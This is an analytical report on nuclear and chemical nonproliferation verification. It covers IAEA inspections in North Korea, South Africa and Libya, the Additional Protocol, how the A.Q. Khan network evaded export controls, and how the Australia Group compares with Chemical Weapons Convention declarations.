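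North Korea refused to let inspectors sample the sites, saying that both were military and that the agency had no business using information from a third party. The complaint about outside information is serious, because a hostile government could supply misleading intelligence to get inspectors into a rival's military bases. The IAEA answered that its own samples had raised the doubts, and that it could not then ignore evidence of where the missing waste might be. That is a good answer in this case, because the laboratory results had shown that something was wrong before the satellite pictures showed inspectors where to look.

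On 9 February 1993 Blix formally requested a special inspection. The safeguards agreement allows such an inspection when the IAEA considers a state's information inadequate, but the agency had never before requested one at an undeclared site. North Korea announced on 12 March that it would leave the NPT. On 1 April the agency's board found North Korea in non-compliance and reported the case to the Security Council.

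The inspectors had quickly detected that North Korea's 1992 declaration was false, but they could not resolve the discrepancies. The IAEA later reported that in March 1994 North Korea prevented them from doing some of the agreed work at its plutonium separation plant. *IAEA's Activities in North Korea* (1998), a report by the US Congress's auditor, GAO, found that the IAEA still had extensive work to do before it could verify the declaration, and that North Korea was still refusing environmental sampling at some facilities. North Korea tested its first nuclear device in 2006.

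### South Africa's old records

South Africa's government was willing to let inspectors look, but much of what they needed to check had happened years earlier. The country had produced highly enriched uranium at a pilot plant from 1978 to 1989, outside safeguards. When it joined the NPT in 1991, it presented its stock to the IAEA. Demetrius Perricos, who worked on the case, recalled in PNNL's interviews that the stock was some hundreds of kilograms of enriched uranium. Inspectors could confirm the declared amount by weighing it, but to find out whether South Africa had kept some back, the agency had to estimate how much it had ever made.

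The IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992) describes how a team of senior inspectors went about this. The safeguards agreement obliged South Africa to keep records for only five years, but many records from as far back as the mid-1970s had survived. The team obtained logs of the uranium entering and leaving the plant, figures on which parts had been running, and data on electricity use since 1980. It also took environmental samples and visited every location it asked to see.

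With these records the inspectors could make two checks. They could check whether the uranium-235 that entered the plant over its lifetime equaled the amount in the enriched product and the depleted leftovers, plus losses. They could also compare the declared output with what the plant could have produced in the time it was running. A large shortfall in either check might point to a hidden stock.

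The first balance showed an apparent discrepancy. Depleted uranium made up a large part of the total, but managers had seen little financial value in it and had not measured it carefully. In September 1992 the team reported that it had found no evidence that the declaration was incomplete, and it continued to examine the discrepancy.

Six months later President F.W. de Klerk announced that South Africa had built nuclear weapons and dismantled them. The country had built six complete devices and parts of a seventh, according to the IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993). The weapons makers had melted down the uranium and returned the last of it to the country's Atomic Energy Corporation ten days before the safeguards agreement took effect, so the material was already in the initial report.

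The inspectors had therefore been right about the uranium in their 1992 investigation, but had not found out what South Africa had used it for. They had visited Vastrap, a military range in the Kalahari Desert, and reported no evidence of nuclear testing there. South Africa had dug two shafts at Vastrap in the 1970s for nuclear tests, but had not tested a device there.

After the announcement, the team returned with weapons experts. They traced the transfers of highly enriched uranium between the Atomic Energy Corporation and the weapons makers, and concluded that all of it had come back. They also reviewed many thousands of operating records from the pilot plant. Technical reports explained chemical losses specific to the plant's process, and the apparent discrepancy shrank to within normal measurement uncertainty. The agency concluded that the declared amount was consistent with what the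 plant could have made.

*Highly Enriched Uranium Inventories in South Africa* (Institute for Science and International Security, 2015) says that operating problems kept the plant's output of weapon-grade uranium below expectations. Without the detailed records, inspectors might have estimated output from the plant's design and looked for uranium that had never existed.

Even with this much cooperation, gaps remained. South Africa had destroyed most of the programme's classified documents by the day before de Klerk spoke. Nobody had kept records of the natural and depleted uranium sent to the weapons programme. The inspectors had not yet resolved a separate discrepancy at the larger plant that made low-enriched reactor fuel.

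The Atomic Energy Corporation also refused to identify the suppliers of uranium it had imported outside safeguards, and withheld the shipping documents. Inspectors could account for the imported material without learning who had sold it, so a reliable finding that a state's declaration is complete can still leave its supply network intact.

### What the Additional Protocol added

The cases of Iraq and North Korea convinced the IAEA that it had to look for undeclared activities as well as check declared material. According to an IAEA summary, the agency could introduce some stronger measures under existing agreements but needed new legal authority for others. In May 1997 its board approved the Model Additional Protocol (INFCIRC/540), which each state decides separately whether to accept.

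A state with an Additional Protocol must declare much more than its nuclear material. It reports on uranium mines, certain nuclear research that uses no nuclear material, and workshops that make certain specialised equipment. It also describes every building on a nuclear site, including those that contain no nuclear material.

Inspectors can then ask for complementary access, which lets them visit places not covered by ordinary inspections to check for undeclared activity or resolve a question. They normally give 24 hours' notice, but if they are already on a nuclear site, they can ask to see another building there with as little as two hours' notice. The state may protect commercial secrets or other sensitive information, but it has to let inspectors do enough to answer their question.

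The protocol also gives inspectors a clearer right to take environmental samples, including at locations the state has not declared. If the state cannot provide access to such a location, it must try to satisfy the agency another way, such as by allowing samples nearby. Sampling across a wide area needs separate approval from the board.

Baute argued that if inspectors had had these powers in 1991, they would have prevented most of the secret work in undeclared buildings at Tuwaitha. This is plausible because the buildings were inside a centre that inspectors already visited. But the protocol may not have stopped the programme, because Iraq could have moved the work elsewhere sooner, and inspectors would then have needed a reason to go there. Baute thought they might have found such a reason by combining a wider declaration with published information and reports from other governments.

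The protocol also connects safeguards to trade. Every quarter, an exporting state reports each shipment of listed nuclear equipment, including what it sent, how much, when, and where the recipient intends to use it. If the IAEA asks, the importing state has to confirm what the exporter reported. This is a limited form of declaration matching, which compares an exporter's report with an importer's to find gaps. If an exporter reports 12 items and the importer acknowledges 10, inspectors can ask about the other two.

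The reporting requirement has a large gap, however. It covers equipment of the kind on the NSG's trigger list but not most dual-use items, so machine tools like those Iraq bought would not appear. It also depends on the exporting government knowing about the sale and the goods' real destination. A smuggler who deceives the licensing office will usually keep the shipment out of the IAEA's reports too. Libya's and Iran's concealed purchases exposed this weakness.

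The protocol also cannot force a state to admit inspectors. Before it existed, the agency already had the right to request a special inspection in North Korea, and North Korea refused. But the protocol lets inspectors request access routinely, before a dispute becomes an international crisis, and a state's refusal of a routine request is an early warning.

### The countries outside the protocol

In June 2025, 144 states had an Additional Protocol in force, including some with nuclear weapons. Most states with neither nuclear weapons nor a protocol in force have little nuclear activity, but important exceptions at the end of 2024 included Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Saudi Arabia, Syria and Venezuela. Algeria had signed a protocol in 2018 but not brought it into force, according to the IAEA's *Conclusion of Additional Protocols* (2024).

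Iran signed a protocol in 2003 but never ratified it. It applied the terms for two periods, the second under the 2015 nuclear deal. In February 2021 it told the IAEA that it would stop, according to a timeline from ABC 17 News. Inspectors kept their rights under Iran's comprehensive safeguards agreement but lost the wider declarations and access that the protocol had provided.

Brazil objects in principle to making the protocol the standard for safeguards because states accept it voluntarily, according to Hiroshima for Peace. Brazil is right on the law, since the NPT requires a safeguards agreement and does not mention the protocol. South Africa also regards the protocol as voluntary but wants every state to adopt one. In practice, inspectors can do considerably less in Brazil than in South Africa, which has had its own protocol since 2002.

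Some states have even weaker obligations. Equatorial Guinea, Guinea, Somalia and South Sudan had no comprehensive safeguards agreement at the end of 2024, according to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor. Others have a small quantities protocol, which suspends most safeguards procedures for states with very little nuclear material. In 2005 the IAEA's board decided that the original version was a weakness in the system and approved a stricter one. Fifteen states were still using the original at the end of 2024, and the IAEA no longer draws safeguards conclusions for them. Saudi Arabia gave up its small quantities protocol in 2024, so it now has to accept fuller inspection, though it still has no Additional Protocol.

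### How much a clean inspection proves

When inspectors find nothing, the value of that result depends on how likely they were to find something. Let p be the chance, before an inspection, that a state has a secret plant, and d the chance that inspectors would detect it if it existed. If they find nothing, the remaining chance that there is a secret plant is:

p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

Suppose p is 10 percent. If inspectors have only a 5 percent chance of detecting the plant, a clean inspection lowers the figure only slightly, to about 9.5 percent. With a 90 percent chance, it falls to about 1 percent.

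Inspectors cannot measure d this neatly in practice, but the cases show what raises it. Old production records and free access to the sites raised it in South Africa. Laboratory analysis and another government's satellite pictures did so in North Korea, as did surprise visits, intelligence and equipment suppliers' records in Iraq after 1991. Before 1991, inspectors in Iraq had almost none of this, and they would not have learned about the other buildings at Tuwaitha by weighing the declared uranium more accurately.

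## How did the A.Q. Khan network get past both systems, and what ended it?

For almost three decades, A.Q. Khan's network exploited the same gap between export licensing and IAEA inspection that Iraq's buyers used. It first bought parts for Pakistan's centrifuges, machines that enrich uranium for reactors or weapons, and later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

### Buying for Pakistan

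Khan took centrifuge designs out of the Netherlands in the 1970s and used them to start Pakistan's enrichment programme. *The A.Q. Khan Illicit Nuclear Trade Network and Implications for Nonproliferation Efforts* (Albright and Hinderstein, 2006) describes how he relied on foreign businessmen and experts, especially in Europe, because Pakistan's industry was too weak to build the machines alone.

Neither system could do much to stop Khan from equipping Pakistan's enrichment plant. Pakistan had not joined the NPT, so it had no duty to declare the plant or admit inspectors. The NSG had no dual-use list until 1992, so its controls did not cover many of the industrial goods Khan needed.

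American and other intelligence agencies watched Khan from the late 1970s, but the purchases continued and Pakistan made large amounts of weapon-usable uranium. In 2006 its programme still depended on foreign spare parts, materials and instruments, so supplier governments might have slowed it even then.

### From buying to selling

Khan gradually turned his import business into an export business. By the mid-1990s Pakistan had replaced its first type of centrifuge with a better one, which left him with surplus machines to sell. He also had suppliers, shippers and detailed manufacturing instructions. By the late 1990s he could sell a customer the equipment to make weapon-grade uranium and a weapon design. Albright and Hinderstein list profit first among his motives, followed by pan-Islamism and hostility to Western controls.

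Some customers hesitated, including Iraq. In October 1990, two months after Iraq invaded Kuwait, an intermediary offered Iraqi intelligence Khan's help with enrichment and weapon design. He said Khan could get materials from Western Europe through a company he owned in Dubai. Iraq's nuclear officials suspected a trap but wanted a sample. They later told inspectors that none had arrived, possibly because the Gulf War began three months after the offer.

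The evidence about North Korea is thinner. Khan travelled there and North Koreans visited his laboratory, but Pakistan said the visits concerned conventional weapons. Albright and Hinderstein nevertheless found strong evidence that North Korea had received centrifuge parts and know-how. They also report that observers think the Pakistani government was more likely to have known about or approved the sales to North Korea than those to the other two main customers. If it did, stricter licensing in Pakistan would not have stopped the sales to North Korea, because the government issuing the licences would have been willing to allow them.

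The network's methods worked well against officials who judged one transaction at a time. Its coordinators split the work among manufacturers in several countries, and many of them did not know what their parts were for. Some of the equipment the network bought was good enough for the job but was not on the control lists.

Goods often travelled through Dubai's free trade zone, which had few meaningful controls. Most of what investigators found in Libya had gone through Dubai, some of it more than once. The coordinators also moved production to countries that had capable factories but weak export laws or little nuclear knowledge. This was possible because a factory could follow Khan's manuals without understanding the finished machine.

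Other middlemen also hid their customers' identities. In 1986, engineers working for another of Libya's suppliers designed four nuclear facilities. They told investigators they knew that the work was secret and that the climate would be hot and dry, but not who the client was, according to the IAEA's closing report on Libya, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Socialist People's Libyan Arab* (2008).

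### A factory outside the NSG and one inside it

Scomi Precision Engineering, a Malaysian company, made thousands of aluminium centrifuge parts for Libya. Blackford (2005), in *Multilateral Nuclear Export Controls After the A.Q. Khan Network*, says Scomi's contract covered about 15 percent of the components the network planned to supply.

Malaysian police investigated and concluded that the company had broken no law. Malaysia's nuclear licensing act did not cover the parts, and the country did not belong to the NSG. The police also argued that the NPT did not list centrifuge parts. Blackford concedes that this argument was plausible because Malaysia did not belong to the Zangger Committee, whose list fills that gap in the treaty.

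South Africa belonged to both the Zangger Committee and the NSG, and had a non-proliferation law and an Additional Protocol in force. Yet a South African company, Tradefin Engineering, allegedly made piping and other equipment for Libya's planned enrichment plant. In September 2004 the authorities seized eleven containers of the equipment before it left the country, but they had apparently not known about the work until foreign investigators told them.

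South Africa had also let Tradefin export a Spanish-made lathe to Dubai, although the lathe was on the NSG's dual-use list. Investigators later found it in Libya, and Spain had probably never approved a sale there.

A country's NSG membership could even help smugglers, because members tended to trust one another. Asher Karni, a suspected trafficker in a separate case, allegedly asked a French firm for dual-use electrical parts for Pakistan and learned he would need a licence. He then approached an American firm and named South Africa as the destination, so no licence was needed. After a tip, US authorities had the parts disabled, but South Africa still let the shipment go on to Pakistan in 2003.

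The IAEA traced the equipment for Libya's largest order to suppliers in 13 countries. Eight belonged to the NSG: Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, South Africa, Spain, Switzerland and Turkey. The other five were Liechtenstein, Malaysia, Pakistan, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. Admitting Malaysia to the group would therefore have changed nothing for most of the network's supplier countries.

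South Africa's laws did help afterwards, because they let prosecutors charge two men. The charges over the lathe fell under the non-proliferation law, and those over the centrifuge equipment fell under an act that requires a licence to possess it. Malaysia had no non-proliferation law, so it detained Khan's business partner, B.S.A. Tahir, without charge as a threat to national security.

### What Libya bought and what it declared

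Libya's comprehensive safeguards agreement took effect in July 1980. Its declared programme then consisted of a research reactor and a small test assembly, both at the Tajura nuclear centre. Libya later confirmed that it had been trying to develop nuclear weapons from the mid-1980s until 2003.

Khan first offered to sell centrifuge technology to a senior Libyan official in January 1984. Libya declined because it lacked the necessary people and industry. After more meetings between 1989 and 1991, it bought design documents and some components, but Libyan officials thought they had overpaid. Much of the equipment they had ordered stayed in storage in Dubai, where Iranian scientists saw it and received some of it.

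Libya approached the network again in 1995. The main purchases that followed appear in the IAEA's reports:

| Item | What Libya sought | What had arrived by December 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| Older centrifuges | 20 complete machines and parts for 200 more | The 20 machines and most of the parts, starting in 1997 |
| Newer centrifuges | 5,000, later raised to 10,000 | Two test machines in 2000 and many parts from December 2002, but not enough for a complete machine |
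| Uranium hexafluoride, the form of uranium that centrifuges use | 20 tonnes | About 2 tonnes, in three cylinders, in 2000 and 2001 |
| Workshop for making centrifuge parts | One workshop | An extensive collection of machine tools and other equipment |
| Weapon design | Not stated | Documents, in late 2001 or early 2002 |

To fill the order for 10,000 centrifuges, the network had to supply about a million parts, because each machine has roughly 100 different components. Albright and Hinderstein estimate that the finished plant could have made enough highly enriched uranium for more than ten nuclear weapons a year.

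A centrifuge also needs all of its parts. None of the rotating parts for the newer centrifuges had arrived, so Libya could not assemble any from the parts it had received. Stopping one essential component can therefore be more effective than stopping a large share of the others, at least until the buyer finds another source.

Libya's violations of its safeguards agreement concerned nuclear material and facilities. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement of the Socialist People's Libyan Arab* (2004) describes unreported uranium imports, undeclared uranium experiments and missing design information for several sites, including a pilot centrifuge plant. Libyan scientists had also separated a small amount of plutonium. Even if Libya had accounted accurately for all its nuclear material, those accounts would not have shown the centrifuge parts, which were the network's biggest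 sale.

Libya did some of its undeclared work at Tajura, the centre with the declared reactor, much as Iraq had done at Tuwaitha. In 1982 Libya asked the IAEA's technical cooperation department to help it produce uranium fluoride. The department declined, but in 1985 it provided a small training project in fluoride chemistry.

In 2002 Libya bought about 16 kg of uranium compounds for laboratory use, and most of the bottles had labels for materials unrelated to uranium, which would have made accounting even harder. By then Libya was also moving equipment between sites for security, and in April 2002 it took apart its unfinished centrifuge installation and moved it to another location.

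### Iran's earlier purchases

Iran became Khan's first major foreign customer in 1987, when it acquired centrifuge designs and samples. In 1994 and 1995 Tahir sent it two containers of older centrifuges, according to the Malaysian police. Iran had also received drawings of the newer type by 1996. It told the IAEA that its officials had met with the network 13 times between 1994 and 1999.

Like Libya, Iran had a comprehensive safeguards agreement but no Additional Protocol in force. It was building a large enrichment plant at Natanz before the IAEA knew of the site, which an Iranian opposition group revealed publicly in August 2002. When inspectors first saw the centrifuges in February 2003, about sixteen years after the first sale, they recognised a Dutch design with distinctive modifications, which was an important clue to the supplier.

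Buying from Khan had let Iran skip many difficult research steps. Iran also gave a less credible account of its purchases than Libya did later. It had received drawings of the newer centrifuge years before 2002, and inspectors doubted its claim that it had not worked on the centrifuge until then. The IAEA's board asked other countries to help answer the remaining questions about Iran's programme, because much of the evidence was outside the country.

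### The BBC China

Western intelligence agencies saw signs of Khan's sales to Iran and North Korea throughout the late 1980s and 1990s. When the United States raised them with Pakistan, Pakistan usually denied everything. The United States was unwilling or unable to show enough evidence to change Pakistan's position, and it had other priorities in the relationship. Khan also ran the laboratory that made Pakistan's weapon material and had become a national hero, so his government had strong reasons to protect him.

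By early 2003 the American and British governments were worried enough to act. That October they learned that the BBC China, a German-registered ship, was carrying Malaysian centrifuge parts from Dubai to Libya. German and Italian authorities helped divert it to Italy, where officials seized the parts. Kerr (2006) cites a report by the journalist Ron Suskind that the CIA had recruited Urs Tinner, a member of the network, who told the agency about the shipment.

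In this operation, the United States and its allies missed many parts made in Turkey that were also on the ship. One container of parts reached Libya in March 2004, and Libya told the IAEA about it.

On 19 December 2003 Libya announced it was giving up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes. American officials gave the seizure much of the credit. John Bolton, then a senior State Department official, said it had played a major and perhaps decisive part. But Libya had opened secret talks with Britain and the United States in March, seven months before the seizure. The seizure more likely made it harder for Libya to hide its programme during those talks. Blackford reports a similar view, that the seizure persuaded the Libyan leader to reveal much more.

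### Checking Libya's account

Libya agreed to act as if an Additional Protocol were in force from 29 December 2003, although the protocol did not take effect until August 2006. It also gave inspectors access beyond what the protocol required. Between January and March 2004 the United States removed the centrifuges and related equipment, many of them still in unopened boxes.

On 10 March the IAEA's board found that Libya had violated its safeguards agreement. It praised Libya's cooperation and reported the case to the Security Council "for information purposes only", according to IAEA (2004). North Korea had been referred to the Council after refusing access, so the board was clearly treating Libya, which had confessed, differently.

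Inspectors then had to check whether the confession was complete. At Sabha, in southern Libya, they counted all 6,367 drums of uranium ore concentrate. They measured the uranium in 160 drums chosen at random, and weighed and sampled another 23. The uranium producers' documents confirmed the total.

The purchases were harder to check. IAEA investigators confirmed in August 2004 that the network had arranged the production and delivery of parts for the 10,000 machines. But Libya's first account left out its dealings with Khan before 1995, and the agency learned about them only in early 2007, from members of the network. Libya blamed reorganisations for the loss of many records.

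The IAEA called Libya's statements "consistent" with its findings when it had enough information to confirm them, and "not inconsistent" when it lacked that information but had no credible evidence against them. In 2008 it used the weaker phrase, "not inconsistent", for its overall conclusion about Libya's programme. It had found no sign that Libya had worked on a weapon, although it had earlier expressed surprise at Libya's claim to have ignored the design documents.

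The IAEA also couldn't establish where the uranium hexafluoride had come from. According to the Arms Control Association, Malaysian police cited American and British intelligence officials in saying that a shipment had gone from Pakistan to Libya in 2001. An IAEA official mentioned uncorroborated information pointing to North Korea. By 2008 the agency had traced the route of the cylinders, but it had found no match for the impurities in the uranium.

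### What happened to the network

Libya's disclosures put Pakistan under heavy pressure. In early 2004 US Secretary of State Colin Powell told President Pervez Musharraf that the United States was about to make its evidence public. Khan was soon in custody and confessed to supplying Libya, Iran and North Korea. He said he had acted without his government's knowledge, a claim many experts doubted.

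Musharraf's government gave Khan a conditional pardon and kept him under house arrest. By mid-2006 it had prosecuted none of the many Pakistanis it had detained in the case. The IAEA could send Khan written questions but could not interview him.

Other governments did bring charges. The two men in South Africa, Gerhard Wisser of Germany and Daniel Geiges of Switzerland, later pleaded guilty and received suspended prison sentences. A Swiss court convicted Urs Tinner in 2012, but he did not have to return to prison. These penalties are light for helping to build a secret enrichment plant, but they may still deter engineers and business owners, who risk arrest and ruin even if they avoid a long sentence.

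The arrests did not recover the network's information. The IAEA warned in 2008 that members had held sensitive information electronically, including information on weapon design. Seizing a container takes it out of use, but seizing a file may leave copies that authorities have not found.

### The Proliferation Security Initiative

American officials often presented the BBC China seizure as a success for the Proliferation Security Initiative (PSI), in which governments cooperate to stop weapons-related shipments at sea, on land and in the air. President George W. Bush had launched the PSI in May 2003, before the seizure. The case gave the initiative's supporters a powerful example, and in February 2004 Bush called for expanding it as part of his response to the network.

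The Proliferation Security Initiative is meant to stop illicit goods in transit, where both systems are weak. Participants agree to review their laws, name contacts for urgent requests and train together. It has no formal organisation and gives governments no new legal powers. The United States also negotiated separate agreements with countries including Panama and Liberia, which have the most foreign vessels on their registers, to speed up permission to board ships.

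There is good reason to doubt Albright and Hinderstein's view that the initiative deserves credit for the seizure. In *Key U.S. Interdiction Initiative Claim Misrepresented*, Boese reports that John Wolf, the US assistant secretary of state for non-proliferation at the time of the seizure, told him the operation was "separate" and came from earlier efforts to track Khan. A foreign official who knew about the operation agreed. The State Department replied that any successful interception involving participating countries counted as a success for the initiative.

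With a definition that broad, officials could credit the initiative with work that governments would have done anyway. In 2006 another US official said it had helped stop more than 30 shipments, according to the Arms Control Association. Critics in an Arms Control Association article pointed out that nobody had published a comparable figure for the years before the initiative began. A rise in stopped shipments could also mean smugglers were making more attempts.

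Boese's *Interdiction Initiative Successes Assessed* describes the cases the United States later disclosed, which involved refused export licences, customs stops and aircraft denied permission to cross a country's airspace, rather than naval boardings. In these cases the initiative helped national export controls work. But its coverage had serious gaps. The Congressional Research Service's *Proliferation Security Initiative (PSI)* lists China, Pakistan and South Africa among the countries outside it.

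### How the two systems did on the five tests

Supplier controls kept Iran and Libya from buying a complete enrichment plant from traditional suppliers, which would have been the easiest route, but did not keep them from getting the parts. According to Blackford, those suppliers had not exported a complete enrichment or reprocessing plant since the 1970s, and without that restraint the two countries might not have needed Khan. Safeguards are not designed to block sales, though Blackford thinks Iran and Libya went to Khan largely to keep their enrichment plants away from inspectors.

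Libya still had no working enrichment plant almost twenty years after Khan's first offer. Export controls deserve some credit for this delay, because they pushed Libya towards a costly and unreliable supplier. However, Libya blamed the failure of the first offer on its shortage of skilled people, and the failure of the 1991 deal mainly on the Security Council's 1992 embargo. In Iran's case, the network probably saved more time than was lost to the controls.

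Neither system detected the main sales in time. No known licence refusal by an NSG member exposed Libya's order, and inspectors missed undeclared work in Libya for more than two decades. Inspectors in Iraq did get an early warning in 1995, when they obtained the Iraqi memo about Khan's 1990 offer. They asked Pakistan about it, but Pakistan and Khan denied the offer, and the question was still open when inspectors left Iraq in December 1998. Intelligence agencies did better, but they had watched Khan for about 25 years before their governments moved to close the network.

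The IAEA was much better at identifying those responsible once it had access to Libya's payment records, shipping documents and interviews with network members. In May 2005 Pakistan also supplied centrifuge components for testing, and the results supported Libya's claim that enriched uranium particles on its equipment had come from abroad. Supplier groups have no investigators, so this work fell to national police and prosecutors, who often knew nothing until the IAEA or another government contacted them.

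Diplomacy did the most to reverse Libya's programme, with help from intelligence and the seizure. Safeguards then gave Libya a credible way to prove that it had disarmed. Without inspectors, other governments would have had to rely on the word of Libya, or of the United States and Britain, which had invaded Iraq less than a year earlier over weapons that Iraq turned out not to have.

### Would stricter rules have stopped it?

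If Libya had brought an Additional Protocol into force in the 1990s, the wider access would have given inspectors a fair chance of finding traces of the undeclared uranium experiments at Tajura. But Libya kept its centrifuge equipment at other sites, mostly around Tripoli, and inspectors would have needed a reason to request access to them.

The protocol's trade reports would probably not have provided that reason, because the exporting country has to report first. Pakistan and Malaysia had no duty to report at the time. South Africa did, but its government apparently knew nothing about the centrifuge equipment. Even an honest report from Malaysia might have named Dubai as the destination.

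If protocols had been in force everywhere, the agency might have noticed that Dubai was receiving centrifuge parts although it had no enrichment plant. Blackford points out that Malaysia would have had to report the parts on the BBC China, despite the police's claim that they were too basic to count. Albright and Hinderstein also want states to report more dual-use exports, because smugglers often get licences for these goods by giving a false end use. Inspectors could then compare many approvals that looked harmless separately.

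Universal catch-all controls would have filled a different gap by letting any government stop unlisted goods if it knew where they were going. Some of the machine tools in the Libyan workshop were not on the dual-use list. Germany used such a power in 2003 to block a shipment of aluminium tubing to North Korea. The tubing fell just below the specifications on the NSG's list, but German officials concluded that North Korea wanted it for centrifuges.

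Malaysia could also have used a catch-all rule against Scomi's parts, although an ordinary control list would have covered them too. Either way, its officials would have needed to know what the factory was making. Britain and the United States had collected evidence about the network by early 2003, and if Malaysia had had either kind of law, a warning from them might have stopped the parts before they left the factory.

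Without such a warning, the rule would probably have achieved little. South Africa failed to keep track of a lathe that was already on the list, so its officials probably would not have stopped less obvious goods. A universal rule would probably have made the network's work slower and riskier once intelligence agencies were willing to share what they knew. Before then, most of its orders would still have looked like ordinary trade.

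## Did the Australia Group or the Chemical Weapons Convention do more against chemical procurement?

Chemicals allow a closer comparison of export controls and declarations than the Khan case, in which export officials and nuclear inspectors were often checking different goods. The same drum of chemicals may need an export licence under Australia Group rules and also count towards the totals that the seller's and buyer's governments report to the OPCW.

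### Iraq's suppliers

In 1984 United Nations investigators found that Iraq had used mustard and nerve agents in its war with Iran. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fact Sheet* (2023), Iraq had obtained some of its precursors, the chemicals used to make such weapons, through legal commercial channels. *The Australia Group at 40* (Brockmann, 2025) adds that Iraq had also bought equipment and materials from several Western states.

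Iraq's use of chemical weapons broke the 1925 Geneva Protocol, but that treaty does not ban making or owning them. No international body had the right to inspect Iraq's chemical plants, and many of the Western companies that supplied them did not need a licence.

Several governments began licensing exports of certain chemicals in April 1984. But they chose different chemicals, and buyers tried to exploit the differences, according to NTI's *Australia Group (AG)*. A year later Australia proposed that these governments align their rules, and 15 of them met with the European Commission in Brussels in June 1985.

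This was late for Iraq, which kept using chemical weapons until the war ended in 1988. A network of Western suppliers also helped Libya build a chemical weapons plant at Rabta in the late 1980s. Brockmann writes that its exposure led to much stronger export controls.

### What the Australia Group controls

In 1989 the Australia Group had a "warning list" of 50 dual-use chemicals and only suggested that members control them. In 1991 the members agreed to control all 50, whatever the destination. The list now has about 90 chemicals.

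The group also began listing equipment in 1991, such as reactors, storage tanks, pumps and valves that a civilian factory could use too. A country that can make its own precursors may still have to import production equipment, so listing it closes a large gap. The Chemical Weapons Convention has no comparable system for reporting trade in equipment. Three more of the group's lists cover biological agents and biological equipment.

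Australia Group members grant most export licences. NTI describes the group's lists as a way to monitor exports, with governments refusing a sale only if they have a particular concern about diversion to weapons. In 2002 the group adopted guidelines for judging applications, along with no-undercut and catch-all rules. Members also meet to discuss individual countries and trends in illicit procurement, and their customs officers and prosecutors present cases to one another.

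The Australia Group keeps its export denials confidential, so outsiders cannot count the sales it has stopped, and the Arms Control Association calls the group's effectiveness difficult to gauge. Members did not always have a full count either, because the United States failed for years to report its refusals to them.

Unlike the other three main supplier groups, the Australia Group does not include Russia. Brockmann finds that it has agreed on changes to its lists more consistently than the other three. In February 2020, for example, it added precursors of Novichok, the type of nerve agent that attackers had used in Britain in 2018. But many important chemical producers are outside the group, including Russia, China and Brazil, and only Mexico and India have joined since 2007.

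### What members of the Convention declare

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans the use of any toxic chemical as a weapon, even one that is not on its three lists of "scheduled" chemicals. For example, a member that gasses people with chlorine, a common industrial gas on none of the lists, violates the treaty. The duty to make declarations is narrower and applies mainly to scheduled chemicals and to large plants that make other organic chemicals.

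The treaty's Verification Annex sets the detailed rules. Most categories have a lower threshold, above which a government must declare a plant, and a higher one, above which the OPCW may inspect it:

| Category | Declaration threshold (per year) | Inspection threshold (per year) | Sites open to inspection, end of 2024 | Inspections in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1: warfare agents and close relatives, with very few peaceful uses | 100 grams for research or medical production; any amount made for protection against chemical weapons | Same | 28 | 11 |
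| Schedule 2: toxic chemicals and precursors with some commercial use | 1 kg, 100 kg or 1 tonne, depending on the chemical | 10 kg, 1 tonne or 10 tonnes | 229 | 42 |
| Schedule 3: chemicals that industry often makes in large quantities | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes | 374 | 10 |
| Other organic chemicals | 200 tonnes in total, or 30 tonnes of one containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | 200 tonnes | 4,441 | 137 |

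A member may hold no more than one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals in total. The site and inspection figures come from OPCW (2025). At the 2024 pace, inspectors would need about five and a half years to visit every Schedule 2 site once, and more than 30 years for each of the last two categories.

OPCW inspectors recorded no "uncertainties" in their 200 industrial inspections in 2024. Eleven inspections left issues that needed further attention, and after 108 inspections the OPCW recommended that the government add information to its declarations. Only six inspections involved sampling and analysis. Routine inspections therefore mostly check declared plants and paperwork, and like IAEA accounting, they are weak against plants that a government never declares.

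The declarations are also less detailed for the more common chemicals. According to the UK government's *Annual Report for 2024 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act*, governments report the production, processing, consumption, import and export of Schedule 2 chemicals, but only the production, import and export of Schedule 3 chemicals. If a factory imports a Schedule 3 chemical and uses all of it, the declarations may show only the import, as part of a national total.

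The Convention sets stricter rules for trade with non-members, which are Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan. Members may not sell them Schedule 1 chemicals or, since April 2000, Schedule 2 chemicals. They may sell them Schedule 3 chemicals only if the buyer's government certifies the end use and promises not to pass the chemicals on. For 2023, seven members declared exports of four Schedule 3 chemicals to three non-members. In restricting this trade, the Convention resembles a supplier group with legally binding rules.

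### The inspection nobody has requested

A member that suspects another of cheating can demand a short-notice challenge inspection anywhere in that country. The accused state has no right to refuse, although it can protect secrets that have nothing to do with chemical weapons. The OPCW's Executive Council can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters vote within 12 hours. On paper, this is a much stronger power than the special inspection North Korea rejected in 1993.

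By the end of 2024, more than 27 years after the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect, no member had requested a challenge inspection, even of Syria, which many members openly accused of cheating. A government that requests one has to accuse another state openly, and it will be embarrassed if the inspectors find nothing. It may also have to reveal how it knew where to look. The threat of a challenge inspection could still deter some cheating, but it becomes weaker the longer governments go without requesting one.

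### Matching exports with imports

The OPCW compares exporting and importing governments' declarations of trade in scheduled chemicals. A shortfall in the importer's figure may point to a hidden buyer, but the two governments' figures usually differ. For 2023, members declared 1,613 transfers of Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals among themselves, of which 807 were above the declaration threshold. The OPCW found discrepancies in 567 of those 807, or 70 percent, involving 89 countries.

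The OPCW report does not give the causes, but with a rate that high, most are presumably innocent. A cargo may leave in December and arrive in January, so the two governments report it in different years. An exporter may record the country of a trading company instead of the goods' final destination. Two governments may have different rules for counting a diluted chemical, and a small importer may not know it has to report.

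A real diversion would look the same as these mistakes. If five of the 567 discrepancies were diversions, officials would have to resolve more than 110 discrepancies, on average, for each diversion they found. So the OPCW overstates its case when it claims that its verification work, including trade monitoring, ensures that nobody diverts scheduled chemicals.

The figures are much better for Schedule 1 chemicals. The sending and receiving governments both notified and declared 28 of the 29 transfers in 2023. Both must tell the OPCW about each transfer in advance. By contrast, 124 countries traded about 569,000 tonnes of Schedule 3 chemicals. Matching seems to work when transfers are few and reported individually, and to work badly when governments report annual totals for bulk goods.

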